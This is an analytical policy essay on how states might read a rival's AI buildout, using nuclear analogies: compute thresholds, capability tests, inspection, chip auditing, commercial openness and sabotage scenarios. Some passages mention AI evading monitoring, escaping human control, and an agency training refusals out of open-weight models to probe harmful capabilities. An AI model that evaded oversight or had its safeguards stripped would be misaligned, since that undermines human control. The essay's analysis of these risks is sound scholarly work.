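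The answer therefore differs by weapon. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is already close to a cyberweapon, and a state could use it with little more than skilled operators and an internet connection. A state that wanted to hunt submarines with AI would also need sensors in the sea, ships or aircraft to tend them, and crews who trust the results. Rivals can observe much of that equipment. For uses like this, new sensors and weapons would be a better warning sign than the size of a training run, because a commercial AI company has no reason to buy them.

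### Total national computing power

Defenders of compute as an indicator can answer much of this criticism by pointing to a country's total stock of chips. Even if one training run takes little computing, that stock limits how many models the country can train, how many copies it can run and how many experiments its researchers can try. McCandlish criticizes thresholds but still calls compute an important foundation of AI research.

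Pruet and colleagues estimate that more than five million graphics processors in the United States are dedicated to AI. If each achieved the speed and utilization in the earlier example, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 14 hours, or complete roughly 630 runs of that size a year. A country with a tenth as many processors could complete 63. Both countries would be far past the legal threshold, but the United States could test ten times as many ideas.

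The stock of chips matters just as much once a model exists. Generating a token, which is a word or part of a word, takes roughly two operations for every parameter the model uses. If a model uses 100 billion parameters at a time, 100,000 chips running at 10 percent utilization, since generating text is less efficient than training, could produce about 50 million tokens a second. That is enough for a million copies of the model, each generating 50 tokens a second. A thief with the same weights but only 100 chips could run about a thousand copies, too few to use the model on a national scale.

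A country with more chips keeps its advantage when algorithms improve, provided that both countries have the better algorithms. If a new method makes training six times as efficient for everyone, a country with ten times as many chips as its rival still has a tenfold lead. Total compute is therefore a reasonable way to compare countries, but it is a poor way to tell when either has become dangerous, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach any given dangerous capability.

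Pruet and colleagues ask whether a nation with ten times an adversary's computing power could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and they treat the answer as unknown. If abilities improve gradually with more resources, a weaker country loses only a little by waiting and has little reason to attack. If abilities jump at some level of computing power, the weaker country has more to fear from each new data center and a stronger incentive to strike first. That level would be a technical threshold comparable to having enough material for a bomb, but nobody yet knows whether it exists or where it would be.

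Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures for governments to track. National Inference Compute would be the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. The second is close to a breakout time for AI, and it accounts for the fact that a country with many scattered commercial chips may be slower to mobilize in a crisis than one with fewer chips and closer ties between its companies and armed forces.

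Both would measure capability but reveal little about intent, like the 1977 lists of countries with access to fissile material, on which Canada and Belgium ranked high. How a country uses its chips would be more revealing than how many it has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how developers allocate their compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. If a company suddenly moved most of its chips from paying customers to an unexplained project, a rival would have reason to ask why. But a commercial race to build the next model could cause the same shift.

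### Testing capabilities directly

An alternative is to set thresholds by what models can do. A capability test reflects better algorithms, longer thinking and stolen weights, none of which a count of training operations captures. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, and the acceleration began around April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

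OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on pretraining loss, a measure that lies between compute and capability. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Developers would agree on the limits and not cross each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips.

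But Kaplan objects that loss does not capture the reinforcement learning that follows. Three successive Claude models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149. Radar Digital cautions that the companies measured loss on different data and that the index scores come from varying test conditions. The comparison among the three Claude models avoids the first problem and is enough to show that a limit on loss alone would miss real gains. Such a limit might also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

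Kaplan would instead test a finished model's abilities and its capacity to escape monitoring, measure the share of AI development that AI does itself, and place independent evaluators inside the companies. These indicators describe danger better than any number of computing operations, but they are much harder to measure. The evaluation group METR says in the title of its latest review of public models that their capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

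Hickey points out other weaknesses in tests: developers run them inconsistently, a model may have seen the questions during training, and a fixed set of questions can miss dangers nobody thought to ask about. A low score may also mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools, a problem that doesn't arise when a laboratory measures the enrichment of a uranium sample.

Rival governments have a harder time getting access to AI developers than regulators do. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible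 interpretations. Since METR remained quite uncertain even with access to Anthropic, the Chinese government will learn still less from the published version, and American agencies will learn even less about a Chinese developer that admits no evaluators.

A general test would reveal little about intent, even with full access, because commercial customers also pay for skill at programming or science. Narrow tests could be more useful. Unusual skill at tracking mobile missile launchers has few civilian uses, so it is the closest AI equivalent to uranium enriched to 60 percent. However, Hickey expects that a state whose model passed such a test might keep the result secret.

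## Reading a rival's AI without inspectors, through a commercial industry

IAEA inspectors visit a country's declared enrichment plants and the agency reports to other governments, which makes it harder for the country to keep its results secret. Nobody inspects AI developers on behalf of foreign governments. But many developers are companies that sell their models to the public, so a rival can learn things about them that it could not learn about an enrichment plant.

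### What inspectors provide

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a government must give the IAEA lists of all the nuclear material and facilities in the country, along with design information (Congressional Research Service, 2017). According to the IAEA, inspectors then compare a plant's records with the government's reports, verify how much material is there, take environmental samples, and install cameras and tamper-proof seals that keep working between visits.

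In the early decades, inspectors mainly checked that declarations were correct, meaning that the material a government had listed was where it should be. These checks did little to expose Iraq's covert weapons program, which inspectors uncovered only in 1991, after the Gulf War. In 1995 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that inspectors should also verify that declarations are complete, according to a Department of Energy (2021) booklet on safeguards. An optional agreement, the Additional Protocol, helps them do this. It entitles them to information on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and to visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice.

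A worried neighbor therefore starts with a list of what the other country has, checked by someone other than the neighbor's own spies. If inspectors find a violation, the neighbor can cite it when asking other governments for support. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran's failure to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Iran's accusers no longer had to rely on Israeli or American intelligence alone. Israel attacked the next day. The finding did not make the attack lawful, and the head of the IAEA repeated that nuclear facilities must never be attacked.

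Inspections still leave a good deal of doubt. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In 61 others that had also accepted the Additional Protocol, it could reach that conclusion only for declared material.

Governments watching a foreign AI buildout are in a position similar to the IAEA's in Iran. In June 2026 the agency reported that its inspectors had recently had access only to the Bushehr power plant, and that it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. It had been studying commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA at least has a good estimate of how much Iran had when the attacks began, whereas governments have never had a verified inventory of a rival's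 AI buildout.

As an invented example, suppose a program has a 17 percent probability of being a threat, and inspectors would find a violation in 70 percent of threatening programs and 5 percent of harmless ones. Finding a violation would raise that probability to 74 percent, and finding none would lower it to 6 percent. Without inspectors, it stays at 17 percent.

The lack of a declared baseline for AI weakens the other indicators too. A developer that hides a training run usually breaks no promise. Analysts can't compare a leader's claims about AI with an inspector's report, and no neutral laboratory measures a model's abilities for a rival the way laboratories measure uranium particles. With so little evidence, a government is likely to rely on how much it already trusts the builder.

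An agency that inspected all large AI developers in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would be doing more than the IAEA has ever done in either country. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, China or the three other nuclear weapon states it recognizes to accept safeguards. All five have accepted some voluntarily, but the IAEA may inspect only selected civilian sites in those countries, according to the Arms Control Association.

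### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have a theory of why governments accept inspection of some technologies but not others. In 2023 they tested it on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They apply it to AI in the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues.

One of the theory's two variables is distinguishability, which again means how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by a technology's physical features, whether manufacturers develop military and civilian versions differently, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a cargo ship lacks, whereas the same fermenter can make vaccines or biological weapons. If distinguishability is low, a government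 needs a close look to be confident that a rival isn't cheating.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The higher it is, the more inspectors could learn about things they weren't sent to check, and the more a government risks by admitting them. An inspector at a nuclear power plant sees little that would help in a conventional war, but one at a drone factory might discover weaknesses in many other military drones, or a company's trade secrets.

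| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: governments can agree on limits with little need for inspection | Warships and aircraft: governments rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: governments need close inspection and can tolerate it | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology, satellites since about 1970: governments need close inspection but find it too risky |

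Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" for arms control. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance.

Two technologies changed position in the table over time, so they are useful tests. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space program, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still took off from well-known launch pads. American analysts could tell them apart from a distance, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspections.

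Military and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart. By the 1970s both armed forces and companies depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which they feared could attack satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans regarded the shuttle as a civilian vehicle but struggled to find an acceptable way to prove that it was one.

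Contrary to Vaynman and Volpe, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that civil and military nuclear programs are sharply distinct, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to weapons grade or reprocessing plutonium. That is true of the many countries that buy their fuel abroad, but Vaynman and Volpe are considering plants that make fissile material, which can serve either purpose, as in Japan and Iran. On both accounts, civil and military uses are harder to tell apart in AI than in nuclear technology.

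The theory also explains why some governments welcomed nuclear inspectors. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal industrial secrets. But they worried little about their other military secrets, and they saw that inspections would let the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

A comparable arrangement for AI would put the inspected country at much greater risk. Inspectors would probably need to see a model's algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it to work out what it is for. The same information could help a competitor copy the model, and help an enemy find weaknesses in any weapon or intelligence system that relied on it. A data center can also serve both a hospital and an air force, so inspectors would struggle to examine one customer's work without learning about the other's. Vaynman and Volpe conclude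 that AI belongs in the dead zone.

This conclusion is a prediction, because AI was not one of the 24 technologies studied. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons. The dead zone also contained only five technologies, and some of the failed talks had other causes, including the collapse of American-Soviet relations at the end of the 1970s. But the reasoning does not depend on a large sample. If military and civilian AI look the same, most signs will have likelihood ratios near 1, and if inspection is too risky, governments lose the usual way of finding better signs.

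### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

Some heads of AI companies have suggested the IAEA as a model for governing AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that this model would fail for three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium that a few suppliers can withhold. And a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

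Horowitz and Kahn object mainly that AI lacks a controllable ingredient. They describe the nonproliferation system as essentially an export cartel for nuclear materials, which works only if its members control something others need. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many of Nvidia's to China, Chinese firms may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to build on institutions that already set standards for particular uses, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

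They mainly object to nuclear-style attempts to stop AI from spreading, but the point about gradual value is also a problem for inspection. IAEA inspectors look for diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. A model can be used for military work while it remains in civilian use, so there may be no diversion to find. Even with full access, inspectors would need a definition of a violation.

Supporters of chip-based verification dispute the claim about ingredients because so few firms can make advanced chips. A year earlier, Belfield argued that regulators would have to watch only five to ten of the largest companies. He proposed an International AI Agency to monitor national rules, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries without approved rules could not import the best chips. Each chip would have a unique ID number in a registry, and auditors would check a random sample.

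In one of the methods he describes, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, not what it is computing, so the method avoids the fear of espionage but can't distinguish military work from civilian work.

A registry of large chip clusters would still help a rival. If countries had to declare these clusters, hiding one would become suspicious, as hiding a nuclear plant is, even if nobody knew what the declared clusters were used for. Belfield assumed, though, that computing power would keep driving progress, and he accepted that better algorithms would weaken his case. With better algorithms, a dangerous project might fit into a cluster too small to declare.

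*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a narrower agreement. The United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance to give each other some warning, but would not promise to limit them. Data centers would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and a joint office would compare the records with lists of chips.

Daley warns that improvements in monitoring could make such an agreement harder to reach. Monitors who can use AI to catch a hidden run can also use it to infer from the same records how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. A government that fears this will share less data. Its rival will then be less certain and demand more access, which will make the first government more afraid of spying. Daley proposes designing records that separate the evidence of compliance from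 everything else, and letting the inspected country see what the monitors collected. He cites recent research that reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but says nobody has shown that this approach can work against a determined state.

Politicians would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither government based its number on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

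The proposals by Daley and by Vaynman and Volpe share a condition, that being first must not bring a lasting advantage. A country that expects to win everything by being first has no reason to warn its rival. Unfortunately, this means rivals can agree on verification most easily when they have the least to fear from falling behind.

Vaynman and Volpe want to make military uses of AI easier to recognize, so that states can avoid inspecting the AI itself. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would agree that military systems must carry digital watermarks, use special chips or run on separate networks. Companies might join to keep their government customers, much as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that anyone can run a cartel without a scarce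 ingredient, but this one would mostly set standards and reward those who follow them with access to markets and military technology.

The idea borrows from the history of rockets, but nobody had to persuade the superpowers to make their missiles look different, because they put the missiles in silos to protect them from attack. A watermark has no such military benefit, and a government that wanted to hide a system would leave it off. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regular audits of military systems, but auditors would again have to see the secrets that put AI in the dead zone.

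### The Manchester Compact

The newest proposal is the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for in November 2026. Britain hopes to agree on it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. And AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

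The independent checks are the part of the compact most like nuclear safeguards. But the experts would look for dangers such as people losing control of a model, and a developer could pass while its government used the same model to plan an attack. The compact also includes no declaration of chips or training runs. Still, rivals can want it without trusting each other, because an AI system that escaped human control would threaten them all. Inspectors who gained experience on that problem might later be useful for other problems.

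Britain's influence is limited. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, points out that the plan needs the United States and China on board, and President Trump has spoken against global rules that might stifle AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, so it would be asking others to accept checks it has not yet put into law itself. The plan is also new. Shortly before Burnham took office, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself.

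### Learning from what companies sell

In the meantime, a rival can study what AI companies sell to the public, whereas enrichment plants never put their best product on public sale. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, but a Chinese intelligence agency could easily get an account through another country. It could then ask the model thousands of questions and compare the answers with those of Chinese models.

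Companies also publish a lot. They advertise their models' scores on public tests, and outside groups run their own tests. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about major costs and risks, including new government restrictions. Nvidia disclosed the cost of the H20 rule this way, and Chinese officials could use the figure to estimate how much damage the rule had done.

An agency can learn even more from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a customer may not see everything a model can do. To find out what a model could do for someone who meant harm, an agency with the weights can train away those refusals, adapt the model to a military task and test how well it performs, without the developer knowing.

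The best open-weight models are also close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity than Raschka found overall for Kimi. The two estimates are based on different tests and dates, which could explain part of the difference. But a rival worried about an attack should probably give more weight to the cybersecurity estimate.

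Kimi K3.1 Pro sets a minimum for an American analyst's estimate of what Chinese developers can do, but not a maximum, because its developer or another Chinese company may have a better model that it has not released. Raschka's comparison has the same limit on the American side, since it covers only closed models that the public can use.

The small gap should also make some kinds of alarm less reasonable, because a lead in products does not last long if anyone can download a model that matches the leader's products of three months ago. Horowitz and Kahn add that open models may be good enough for most core military functions, including intelligence and logistics, so a country would not need the largest stock of chips to use AI in war. A rival therefore has more countries to watch, although it has less reason to fear the leader's newest product.

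### What companies do not show

Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to remain fairly visible because private companies lead the work and profit from publicity. But they note that a visible commercial industry could serve as cover for military work. Companies can also delay publishing, as OpenAI showed when mathematical work by a model it had not released became known.

Military use is harder to follow. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models was running in a top-secret environment so that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, could evaluate risks. Vaynman and Volpe cite this as an example of openness. The announcement was unusually open for work of that kind, but a rival could learn from it only that the work existed and what its official purpose was. A Chinese analyst could have used Claude every day without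 learning what the American government did with it on its own network.

Some of the openness also depends on domestic politics. The Hoover Institution (2026) notes that the Trump administration has sought to override state AI laws, which include California's disclosure rules. The United States could end these disclosures without notifying China, whereas a country must give three months' notice before leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

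### Can a rival still treat private labs as civilian?

In June 2026 the American government showed how much power it has over AI companies. President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Both were available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

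Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these events and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

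Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the withdrawal of models including Anthropic's Fable. These thinkers, who urged their governments to act, mostly feared losing access. A rival, by contrast, has reason to worry that the American government might get to use a powerful model before anyone else can study it. Even thirty days with a model that finds unknown software flaws could be valuable to a military hacking unit.

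However, a government that can stop a release cannot necessarily direct research, and the June events don't show that the US government told Anthropic or OpenAI what to train. It may have wanted early access for safety testing, which a cautious country would also want. If Anthropic had been a disguised military project, the government would hardly have needed a public export order to control it.

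China's government also has strong control over its companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and American officials often cite it as a reason to distrust Chinese firms. Chinese officials can now make a similar argument about American firms, with better evidence than before. Each side is right that the other's government could make a company help, but almost any government could do this in an emergency, so such power is a weak warning sign. The British and Dutch governments own two thirds of Urenco, and hardly anyone takes this as evidence of a secret weapons program.

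Private ownership or government control is therefore weak evidence of whether a laboratory's work is civilian or military. A rival would learn more from what a government does with its control. Testing a model for a few weeks and then allowing its sale looks like regulation. Keeping a model off the market indefinitely while the armed forces use it, or moving a company's best researchers onto classified work, would look much more like a weapons program.

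More immediately, the June events have made products a less reliable guide to what American companies can do. When a company released nothing for several months, a rival could once guess that it had nothing new worth selling. Now the government may instead have held a model back. As long as the framework's rules are secret, outsiders can't tell how often that happens or whether the government uses the models for anything besides testing.

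### Whether openness reassures or alarms

Inspections showed the Soviet Union that West Germany was not diverting nuclear material to a bomb, which was evidence about its intentions. Anthropic's products are also a form of openness, but they show how capable the company is and very little about what its government intends.

Evidence of capability alarms a rival when it shows more than the rival expected, and reassures it when it shows less. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed many Americans because they had thought China was further behind, and two American cyber models prompted a public warning from China's minister of state security. Cases in which a new AI product visibly calmed a rival government are hard to find. But a government that learns it has overestimated a rival has little reason to say so, and it may drop a plan without outsiders ever hearing of it, so the public record probably exaggerates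 how often openness alarms rivals.

Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, observes that sharing technology and being transparent about its development may ease suspicion but can also help a rival attack. A map of data centers, for example, can help a rival choose targets as well as estimate the size of a buildout. This may be one reason governments that want to look peaceful still keep some things secret.

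On balance, commercial openness probably makes the worst mistakes less likely. A rival that can test this year's products has less reason to imagine a superweapon, and repeated small surprises are easier to absorb than a single large one. But each side learns different things from this openness. American analysts can download China's best open-weight models but know less about its data centers, while Chinese analysts can read American building permits but can only rent the best American models. Each side may therefore misjudge a different part of the other's program, and neither can see much of what the other's armed forces do with their models.

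## Whether alarm about AI leads to the responses seen in nuclear cases

Governments that feared a foreign nuclear program have spied on it, cut off its supplies, offered the country running it a deal, sabotaged it and, in a few cases, bombed it. A government that fears a rival's AI buildout has the same options. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI, predicted that states would use sabotage to stop any rival's bid for AI dominance.

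### The prediction of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. According to Delaney's summary, they forecast that states would launch cyberattacks on a rival's AI data centers, or even physically strike the computing and power infrastructure behind frontier models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A state that expected its bid for AI dominance to fail would then have little reason to make one.

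Each of the argument's five steps depends on something a government would have to observe, even where Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not state it.

| Step | Sign that a government would need to see |
|---|---|
| A state is making a bid for sole control of superintelligence | One project pulling away from all others, with much of the country's computing power behind it |
| The bid would endanger the rival if it succeeded | Evidence that the builder would coerce others, or that it could not control the AI |
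| Waiting has become riskier than acting | A level of progress that marks the last good moment to act |
| The rival can disable the project | Knowledge of which sites and people the project depends on, and how quickly the builder could replace them |
| The builder expects sabotage and holds back | For the builder, evidence that the rival could and would act; for the rival, evidence that the builder has slowed down |

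Outsiders can count chips much more easily than they can learn what the chips are computing, so the signs for the first three steps are hard to read. Uncertainty also compounds with each step. A government that is 70 percent sure of each of the first four steps, given that the earlier ones are true, should be only 24 percent sure that all four are true.

A government might still act on a 24 percent chance if it thought its survival was at stake, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it would. They write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", and they compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors and everyone else to the Aztecs. Mazarr quotes their line about superpowers in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* before arguing against their plan.

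### When the builder is a friend

The second step could be true in two ways. The builder might keep control of a superintelligence and use it against its rivals. Or it might lose control, in which case the AI could harm everyone, including the country that made it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that either outcome would put a rival's survival at risk.

If the danger from AI were an accident, good intentions would be much less reassuring than in most of the nuclear cases. Other governments worried about Argentina's nuclear program but not Belgium's, largely because they judged the two countries' purposes differently. An AI project that risked an accident could alarm a government as much as an enemy's project, even if it were run by an ally or by scientists who sincerely wanted to help humanity.

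The warning signs would also be different, such as skipping safety tests, concealing accidents or letting AI systems do research that no person checks. A government would probably find more of these signs in friendly countries, because they publish and share more. A careless but open ally might therefore look more dangerous than an equally careless rival that reveals nothing.

Civilian nuclear power offers a precedent for alarm about a country that poses no military threat. Austrians voted against nuclear power in 1978, and many later feared an accident at Temelín, a Czech plant near their border. In 2000, Austrian protesters blocked border crossings, and politicians threatened to hold up the Czech Republic's entry into the European Union. That December, the two governments agreed on a safety review and a system for sharing information.

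In the Czech case, fear of a reactor accident led to political pressure and closer checks rather than sabotage. But an accident would have done much of its damage in the Czech Republic, so the Czech government had its own strong reason to prevent one. Some AI developers, by contrast, may underestimate the danger of losing control of their systems, or accept it because they think a less careful competitor would otherwise build them first.

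A government that took this danger seriously would also have to worry about its own developers, because destroying a foreign data center would not prevent the same mistake at home. If a government attacked a rival's project in the name of safety while speeding up its own, the rival would have good reason to doubt the explanation, though the attacker might sincerely believe its own developers were more careful.

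In the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests that states first agree on AI safety standards. A coalition could then enforce them by threatening to use force in extreme cases, such as when a developer removes human oversight from AI systems that do high-risk research. The builder would know in advance which actions could provoke an attack, whereas it would not know this if its rivals attacked out of fear. No such standards exist yet, so a government that attacked today would be relying on its own judgment of the danger.

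### The missing threshold and the number of targets

Mazarr, an analyst at the research organization RAND, and two colleagues had criticized the plan soon after it appeared. They argued that there is no obvious threshold at which a state should attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw.

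They also thought the threat was not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. By contrast, Israel had one main reactor to bomb in Iraq and one in Syria.

The number of targets matters. Suppose a country has 20 large data centers of equal size and a rival destroys 18 of them, leaving a tenth of the computing power. If better methods continue to cut the computing needed for a given capability sixfold each year, the remaining two could do in about 15 months what all 20 could do before the attack. The attacker would have started a war for a delay of about 15 months, or less if the victim rebuilt. By contrast, after Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq needed years to find another route to fissile material, though it also put more people and money into the effort.

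Supporters of the MAIM argument can reply that a saboteur can stop one project without destroying an industry. If a training run depends on a single giant site, or on a few hundred specialists, a saboteur has far fewer targets. The reply is weaker if developers can spread their training over many sites, and a threat of sabotage would encourage them to do so.

Mazarr also objects that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack. The threat of sabotage might therefore lead a builder to hurry or hide its work, when MAIM requires it to hold back. Mazarr adds that MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first, which reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither had much to gain from striking first.

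Mazarr doubts there will be a single moment to fear. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Discoveries would still have to be tested and new weapons built, so the advantages could take years to arrive. He concedes that governments might behave differently if a single, profound threshold did appear.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would also continue its own AI development, watch the other closely, and protect its data centers and the rest of society against AI-enabled attacks. The promise alone would do little to reassure governments that distrust each other, but the protective measures would help even if the other side lied.

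### What AGI could win from a nuclear power

A country has less reason to attack a rival that is building AGI if AGI would not let that rival conquer it. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a country with nuclear weapons would remain very hard to conquer. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its bombs make it quite secure against invasion. AGI might make the American economy many times larger, but Fearon sees no way to turn that wealth into control of Chinese territory.

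Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

A state with AGI could escape this condition only with a nearly perfect defense or a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. For the strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, without being able to rehearse. If it had to destroy 200 weapons and had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13 percent.

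The other side would also adapt. It could build decoys, move its weapons at random or deliver bombs without missiles. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it feared American missile defenses. Fearon notes that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could put theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake.

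Fearon complains that some discussions assume AGI could have any power the laws of physics allow. He argues that, on that assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere immediately. Racing to build AGI first would make no sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough for a state to trust even its own leaders with such power. This argument is a useful check on MAIM, because the fewer limits a writer places on superintelligence, the harder it is to justify letting any state build it.

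Fearon's argument applies to fewer countries and interests than it first seems to. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AGI could help an attacker take territory from them. AGI might also help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. An AI buildout could therefore alarm governments over Taiwan even if neither Washington nor Beijing feared being conquered. Nuclear weapons would also not deter an AI that had escaped human control, a danger on which Fearon says he has no considered view.

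Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary warfare. It predicts that AGI will face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory difficult in wars between great powers. Preventive conflict over AGI should therefore be unlikely, to the extent that policymakers agree with this analysis.

### Mueller on attacking and following

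Policymakers may not agree, a possibility Karl Mueller, who also works at RAND, considers in his essay in the same collection. He writes that AI would increase conflict only if it gave leaders a new reason to attack and deterrence also failed. Most writing on the AI race focuses on the first condition. But wars between states have been exceptional, even though states have hated and feared one another throughout history.

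Mueller expects deterrence to work best against large attacks. Destroying much of the American or Chinese AI industry would take a major bombing campaign, which the victim could trace and might answer with nuclear weapons. Small, deniable attacks are harder to deter because the attacker might hope to escape identification, and even a slim chance of success could justify an attempt that costs almost nothing.

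Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's own AI industry might not deter an attack either. Mueller suggests that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own industry in exchange for damaging the leader's more valuable one. The victim would have to threaten something the attacker valued more, and the attacker might then doubt that the victim would carry out the threat.

China might not want to attack at all. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, learn from them and apply the results faster than the United States does. As a "fast follower", China would make espionage a priority, but sabotage would damage the source of its own progress. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could effectively control an AGI built by a private American company.

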